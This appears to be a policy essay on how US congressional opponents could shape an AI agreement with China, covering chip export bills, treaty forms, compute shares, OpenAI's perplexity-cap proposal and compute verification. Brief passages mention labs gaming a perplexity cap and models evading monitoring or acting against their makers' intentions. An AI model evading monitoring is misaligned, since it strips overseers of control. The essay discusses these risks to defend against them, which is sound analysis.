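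Opposition to these sales is bipartisan. In November 2025, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, proposed a resolution on preserving American "primacy in artificial intelligence" and keeping the most advanced chips from China, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). Like the Jackson amendment, it expressed a view about American strength that senators could support whatever they thought of negotiations.

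### The November rule and the defence bill

The government tightened one restriction on the day that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting computers in data centres abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that, from 19 November, advanced chips require an American licence if they are for a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely.

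The Commerce Department issued that rule, so a president who wanted to offer Beijing easier access could have the department relax it. Congress is now trying to put similar restrictions into a law that he could not change by himself. It is using the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Presidents find the bill hard to veto, and members often attach measures to it that might fail alone.

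In July lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the bill, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compare in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The Senate had put off further action until after the November elections.

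| Measure | Leading sponsor | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Jim Banks | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote use of advanced chips, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for others |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt matching rules |

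All three sponsors are Republicans, but Schumer joined Ricketts in introducing the MATCH Act, and Warren supports all three measures. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of Cotton's bill in March by 42 votes to 0.

The last obstacle among congressional leaders was Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described the terms and cited a Bloomberg report that leaders could release the combined bill within days. Both houses still have to pass the bill, and Trump has to sign it.

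The measures could still change. Last year Nvidia, with support from the White House, got Congress to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. At a hearing on 3 December, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and asked whether he now supported it. Groups representing most of the large AI companies and their suppliers, though not Anthropic, have lobbied against this year's measures. One group wrote that Cotton's tracking requirement would make foreign customers distrust American products. Negotiators have already softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, could service restricted equipment in China with American permission.

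Cotton's bill might also help with a problem that Banks and Van Hollen both raised. Any limit on compute would require some knowledge of where the chips are, and a tracking system would give the American government part of that knowledge. But the system would cover only American chips sent abroad, and China would have little reason to accept American tracking as neutral verification. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, so even the count of American chips would start out incomplete.

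If the bill becomes law in December with these terms, Trump could not offer China Blackwell chips before June 2028, about seven months before his term ends. He could still offer licences for the H200, subject to Congress's 30-day review, though Nvidia has stopped selling that chip in China. Unlike Jackson's request for equal limits in 1972, the ban would bind the president during the negotiation. The ban would not stop him from agreeing to limits on American AI, but he would need far more Senate support for those limits than Van Hollen's letter has attracted.

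## How opponents in Congress could shape an AI agreement

A president who reached an AI agreement with China would have to choose its legal form, and that form would determine how many opponents in Congress were needed to block it. In 1972 Nixon used a treaty for missile defences and a joint resolution for the freeze on launchers. Trump's understanding with Xi about human control of military decisions takes neither form, and Congress has not voted on it.

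### Treaty, joint resolution or handshake

| Form | Votes needed | What opponents could do |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators, if all 100 vote | Defeat it with 34 votes, or attach conditions without the House |
| Joint resolution | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Amend the text in either house |
| Non-binding or unwritten understanding | None | Demand the text, withhold money or pass a law against it |

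The 1961 law that kept Nixon from putting the Interim Agreement into force without Congress still applies, though it now covers only militarily significant limits on American forces and armaments. It would cover a binding agreement on drones that choose their own targets. Commercial AI models are harder to classify, because the same model can write business software and find weaknesses in a military network. A president who wanted to avoid Congress would say that such a model is not an armament.

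Congress would probably get a second chance to shape an AI agreement even after approving a treaty. Private companies own the leading AI models, and the government would probably need a new law to restrict them. Nixon could carry out SALT I by giving orders because the Pentagon controlled every American silo and submarine that the agreement limited.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened private chemical plants to international inspectors, shows how opponents can use that second chance. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. The next year, a law to carry it out let the president refuse an inspection that he thought threatened national security and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Senators could demand similar exemptions for data centres, and China could then claim the same ones.

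If the president did not ask for a vote, Congress could still demand to know what he had agreed to. The Case–Zablocki Act, which Nixon signed in August 1972 while the Senate was debating Jackson's amendment, requires the government to send Congress the text of international agreements that are not treaties, though it does not give Congress a vote. A 1978 amendment required officials to put oral agreements in writing. Since 2023 the act has also covered important non-binding documents, including any that the senior member of either party on the Senate or House foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. But it excludes non-binding documents made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which could include one on military AI.

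In 2015, Congress gave itself a stronger role in reviewing the nuclear deal that President Obama was negotiating with Iran, which he regarded as a political commitment that needed no approval. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which the Senate passed 98 to 1, required him to submit the full text and an assessment of how the United States would verify compliance. It also barred him from easing sanctions set by law while Congress reviewed the deal for up to 60 days. Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval, which he could veto.

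Thirty-four senators can defeat a treaty, but under the review law, 34 could have saved the Iran deal by upholding a veto. Obama never had to veto the resolution of disapproval, because 42 senators blocked it in September 2015. Tom Cotton, who wanted the deal submitted as a treaty, was the only senator to vote against the review law.

An AI version of the law would work best if the president needed something that only Congress could give. In 2015 that was relief from sanctions, and in a deal with China it could be access to chips. The defence bill would let Congress block certain chip licences, so a president who offered chips in return for Chinese restraint would face a review of that part of the deal. If he offered only American restraint, Congress would have little to withhold.

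Opponents could also use spending laws. In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf of Virginia persuaded Congress to bar NASA and the White House science office from spending money on cooperation with China without specific authority. The science office still took part in a dialogue with Chinese officials that spring. Congress's auditors concluded that it had broken the law, while the Justice Department argued that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy this way. Kratsios now runs the science office. Critics of the AI dialogue could try to extend the ban to the Treasury and other departments.

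### Conditions from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

In June 1972 the Joint Chiefs asked for better intelligence, new weapons and vigorous research. Their successors could ask for the same before endorsing an AI agreement, but the effects would differ.

The request for intelligence would do the least harm and might make an agreement possible, since senators would want to know whether China was complying. A request for new weapons would be more difficult to meet. The armed forces would probably ask for an exemption for their own AI systems, and China's would want one too. The chips in a secret military data centre can be identical to those in a commercial one, so each side could use the exemption to hide a forbidden project.

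A promise of vigorous research could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement. Research on Trident did not add a launcher while the Interim Agreement lasted, because the first boat entered service in 1981. In AI, though, better methods can make a model more capable within months and without more chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's AI safety law.

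Some researchers therefore want to be able to limit the research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments might check such a limit, and includes a warning that this work could also guide evaders. If the Chiefs obtained a promise of unrestricted research, there would be no such limit to check.

The Chiefs would also have less authority on AI. Moorer could vouch for SALT I because the services operated the missiles, but the armed forces buy their most advanced AI models from private companies. Senators would have to rely partly on those companies' scientists, who know the most about the models but work for the firms with the most to gain or lose from a limit.

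### Money and appointments

Jackson and Kyl bargained over programmes that only the government would pay for, but AI companies do not need Congress to finance their work. Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Kyl obtained $85 billion over ten years for warheads and their factories, which is less than a tenth of one year's spending on AI infrastructure.

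Opponents would therefore be more likely to ask for changes in the law, such as faster permits for power plants, relief from state AI laws or tighter chip controls. Chip controls would be the most awkward concession for a president to make, because they would take away something he could offer Beijing. Brezhnev signed SALT I even though the United States was going ahead with Trident.

Money could still help with verification, since much of the equipment for checking an AI agreement does not exist yet and Congress could pay to develop it. The closest precedent is Kennedy's 1963 promise of better detection, a concession that made the test ban easier to enforce.

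Jackson's influence over appointments would be easier to copy, because a single senator can delay a nomination. Senators could also ask to put someone they trusted on the delegation, as Jackson did with Rowny. This would give them early warning of concessions they disliked, but Rowny still did not support the treaty after six years in the talks.

The United States no longer has a separate arms control agency for opponents to weaken, because an earlier bargain ended it. In April 1997, six days before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Clinton announced he would fold the agency into the State Department, as Jesse Helms had long demanded. It closed in 1999. The government's experts on testing AI models work at the Commerce Department, in a small centre that the Trump administration renamed and redirected in 2025 without a vote in Congress.

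### What "equal limits" could count

Jackson wrote his rule when the United States had fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. In AI, the United States has far more computing power than China, so a rule against lower American limits would be easy to meet and would do nothing to protect the American lead. A senator with Jackson's aims would more likely ask for limits that preserved the lead, while China would ask for equal ones.

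The size of the lead depends on what one counts.

| Share of the world total | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power owned, end of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% | About 14 to 1 |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 7 to 1 |
| Computing capacity as a whole, 2026 | 46% | 21% | About 2 to 1 |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips and the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. The second is a later Epoch AI estimate based on customs records, which the Taiwanese journalist 何 reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). The third is from the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan, quoted in Li's *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

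China's share of the world's AI chips depends on how they are counted. It is 18 percent if each chip counts once, because Chinese companies depend more on weaker chips, 何 reports. It is about 11 percent if measured by the electricity the chips use, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. A Chinese negotiator would have reason to prefer a measure that made China look stronger if the agreement froze existing shares, and one that made it look weaker if he was asking for compensation.

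An equal ceiling on total computing power would be hard to set. If it matched the American level, it would require no cuts from the United States and give China a right it could not soon use, similar to the one Ford obtained for the United States at Vladivostok. Chinese companies cannot legally buy the best American chips, and Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

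A ceiling at China's level would require the United States to give up about 86 percent of its AI computing power, based on the shares in the second row. A ceiling midway between the two countries' levels, close to where the Vladivostok ceiling fell between the US and Soviet arsenals, would still require it to give up 43 percent. No likely Senate would accept either cut. Congress would more easily approve a freeze at present levels, but China would then be in the position the United States was in during 1972, with lower limits than its rival and politicians at home asking why.

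The two countries could avoid this problem by agreeing that no one would use more than a set number of operations to train a single model. This limit would affect American companies first because they can afford larger training runs. Their larger stock of chips would still be an advantage, since they could carry out many more runs and experiments than Chinese companies and serve many more users. The limit would also not account for improvements in training methods, just as the 1972 limit on launchers did not account for added warheads.

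A limit on what models can do would address the danger more directly. American hawks would have the most reason to object, because the country with the strongest models would have to stop first while the other caught up. They could argue that a pause was worth losing that lead only if China's models were also about to become dangerous.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure of ability that companies could share. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better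 model that gives it one half has a perplexity of 2.

Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and receives rewards for good results.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own perplexity figures and suggested that developers agree on common limits and not cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a broader case for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

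The limits would be commitments by companies, so they would not need a vote in Congress. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, which could be why Kaplan describes the labs as adopting the limits individually. If the labs wanted a firm joint commitment, they might have to ask Congress for protection from antitrust law, and opponents there could then demand concessions in return.

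Kaplan answered on 4 December, welcoming the proposal but naming three weaknesses in the measure. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes them in detail. The first is that perplexity does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a cap would have stopped the weaker model before the stronger one.

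He also argued that the measure is easy to game, because a company could change its training at almost no cost to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A cap would also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that a model will act against its makers' intentions. He suggested also tracking a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

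Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI, so his criticism might have been self-serving, but people with no product to protect have made similar points. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that considers a slowdown urgent. They imagine a company training a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would catch this trick, but they might disagree over subtler ones, such as a change in how the company divides text into tokens. The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that differences in tokens and test data already make scores hard to compare between companies.

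The omission of reinforcement learning is the more serious weakness, because companies could exploit it without cheating. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was much more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall. If the result held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov doubts that it transfers so neatly.

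An American senator could attack a perplexity limit with the arguments Jackson used against launcher counts. The limit would cap the number that was easy to write down and leave out the improvements that mattered most. Without a shared definition, the two sides could have a dispute like the one over "heavy" missiles. The United States would reach the limit first, and Chinese companies could approach it without breaking any rule. But competition would then move to reinforcement learning, where American companies could use their larger stock of chips.

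Larsen and his colleagues still support a perplexity cap if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they expect companies to correct the cap over time. A company standard is easier to correct than a treaty, since changing a treaty's terms would normally require another two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### Checking without a silo to count

Satellites made SALT I possible because missile silos stay in place and have one purpose, but AI chips can be moved between data centres and given different tasks from week to week.

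*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, reports that outsiders can detect a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s. Researchers use the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as a unit of computing power. The figure rests on a single analysis, so it shows that detection is possible at that size, but not that smaller sites would escape it. The survey does not cover how well a government could deliberately hide a site.

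According to Epoch AI's ownership figures, Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, so China's share of about 5 percent was roughly 1 million. A hidden site of 10,000 would hold 1 percent of China's chips, and hiding a tenth of them would take about ten such sites. Smuggling could supply the chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024.

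Neither Banks nor Van Hollen said in his letter how much cheating the United States could detect, and this estimate partly answers that question. It suggests that China could not easily hide a large share of its computing power. But finding a data centre does not reveal what it is used for, and a small share of China's computing power may be enough for research that makes models much better.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts this approach to AI and sets out six layers of checks. These include security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people, such as whistleblowers, who could report a violation. Each layer could catch violations that another missed, but much of the technology needs development and testing before a government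 could rely on it.

Verification could also be politically harder for the United States than for China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which American companies hold about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and China threatens war if they continue towards superhuman systems. The two governments then agree on monitoring that falls mostly on the United States, because most of the chips are there. Senators who distrust China would have to vote on admitting Chinese or international monitors to American data centres. Even if they trusted the monitors, they would worry that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance might expose a company's methods or a military project.

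Senators would first ask how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what either should do after finding a violation. The research is least developed on these questions, and *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover either.

### Do hawks spoil agreements or strengthen them?

People who want an AI agreement have good reason to fear hawks in Congress, meaning members who distrust limits agreed with a rival and want to keep or increase a military advantage. Hawks helped keep SALT II from a vote and defeated the test ban in 1999. When they accepted a treaty, they got weapons in return.

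An AI agreement would be more vulnerable to this kind of bargaining. Nixon could fund Trident and keep the launcher freeze, but a president who promised a crash programme to beat China to automated AI research could hardly keep a mutual pause on that research. Delay would also help opponents more than it did in the 1970s. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. If hearings took a year, models could pass the proposed limits before the Senate voted on them.

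Part of the case for involving hawks is that agreements made without their support can be short-lived. Obama kept the Iran deal without winning over its opponents, and Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, less than three years after it was concluded. The ABM Treaty, which the Senate approved almost unanimously, lasted 30 years before President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002. Bush did not ask the Senate, so a large vote does not guarantee that a treaty will last, but it had made withdrawal harder for his predecessors. Sceptics also won better verification for the two treaties on underground nuclear tests that the Senate approved in 1990.

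Some of the sceptics in 2026 want limits. Within two weeks of Pachocki's proposal, its supporters had found several ways to get around it, and a hostile senator could have found them too. An AI agreement would be better off if the objections came up before it was signed.

Whether hawks help depends largely on what they demand. They can improve an agreement by asking how the United States would detect cheating, because stronger checks benefit both governments if both mean to comply. If they demand faster progress in AI as compensation, they cancel the restraint that the agreement was meant to produce. The same senator may make both kinds of demand, as Jackson did over SALT I, and supporters who need that senator's vote will have to satisfy at least one of them.

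### Private owners and fast change

Nixon and Brezhnev could agree on missile numbers without consulting private owners, because their governments owned the missiles. AI developers often do not own the computers they use. OpenAI mainly uses computers from Microsoft, Oracle and a smaller company, CoreWeave, while Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's. A ceiling on the chips a company owns could therefore limit the cloud companies but not the developers, who could rent elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, the leading developers probably hold less than half of the world's AI chips, so a ceiling on developers alone would not cover most of the computing power.

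Companies would also lobby over ratification. Nvidia has already persuaded Congress to drop one chip measure. Developers could lobby senators from both parties for an agreement that kept out new competitors, or against one that covered their own models. Contractors lobbied for missiles in the 1970s, but they could not deploy the weapons themselves if Congress refused.

Time causes the greatest difficulty. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, during which the Soviet ICBM force grew by about half. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate it would increase about tenfold during talks as long as SALT I's, and about a hundredfold during an agreement as long as the Interim Agreement. A ceiling that seemed strict when signed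 could, by the time it expired, be far too low for peaceful uses, or far too high to prevent anything if methods kept improving.

A country could also gain an advantage more quickly by leaving an AI agreement than by leaving the Interim Agreement. Leaving the Interim Agreement would have required years to build new silos, and the country's rival would have seen them. Larsen and his colleagues warn that companies under a cap would keep discovering better methods without using them. A country that then broke the agreement could apply years of progress at once. The six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required might be long enough for it to reach roughly where it would have been without any limit.

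An AI agreement would need limits that officials could revise often, perhaps through a joint body like the Standing Consultative Commission that Smith negotiated in 1972. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) suggests tracking how much of model development AI does and how well people can monitor that work. These measures would also need regular revision. But opponents in Congress would be reluctant to approve limits that could change after they voted. They could ask for a vote on each revision, and the limits could then change only as fast as the Senate approved them.
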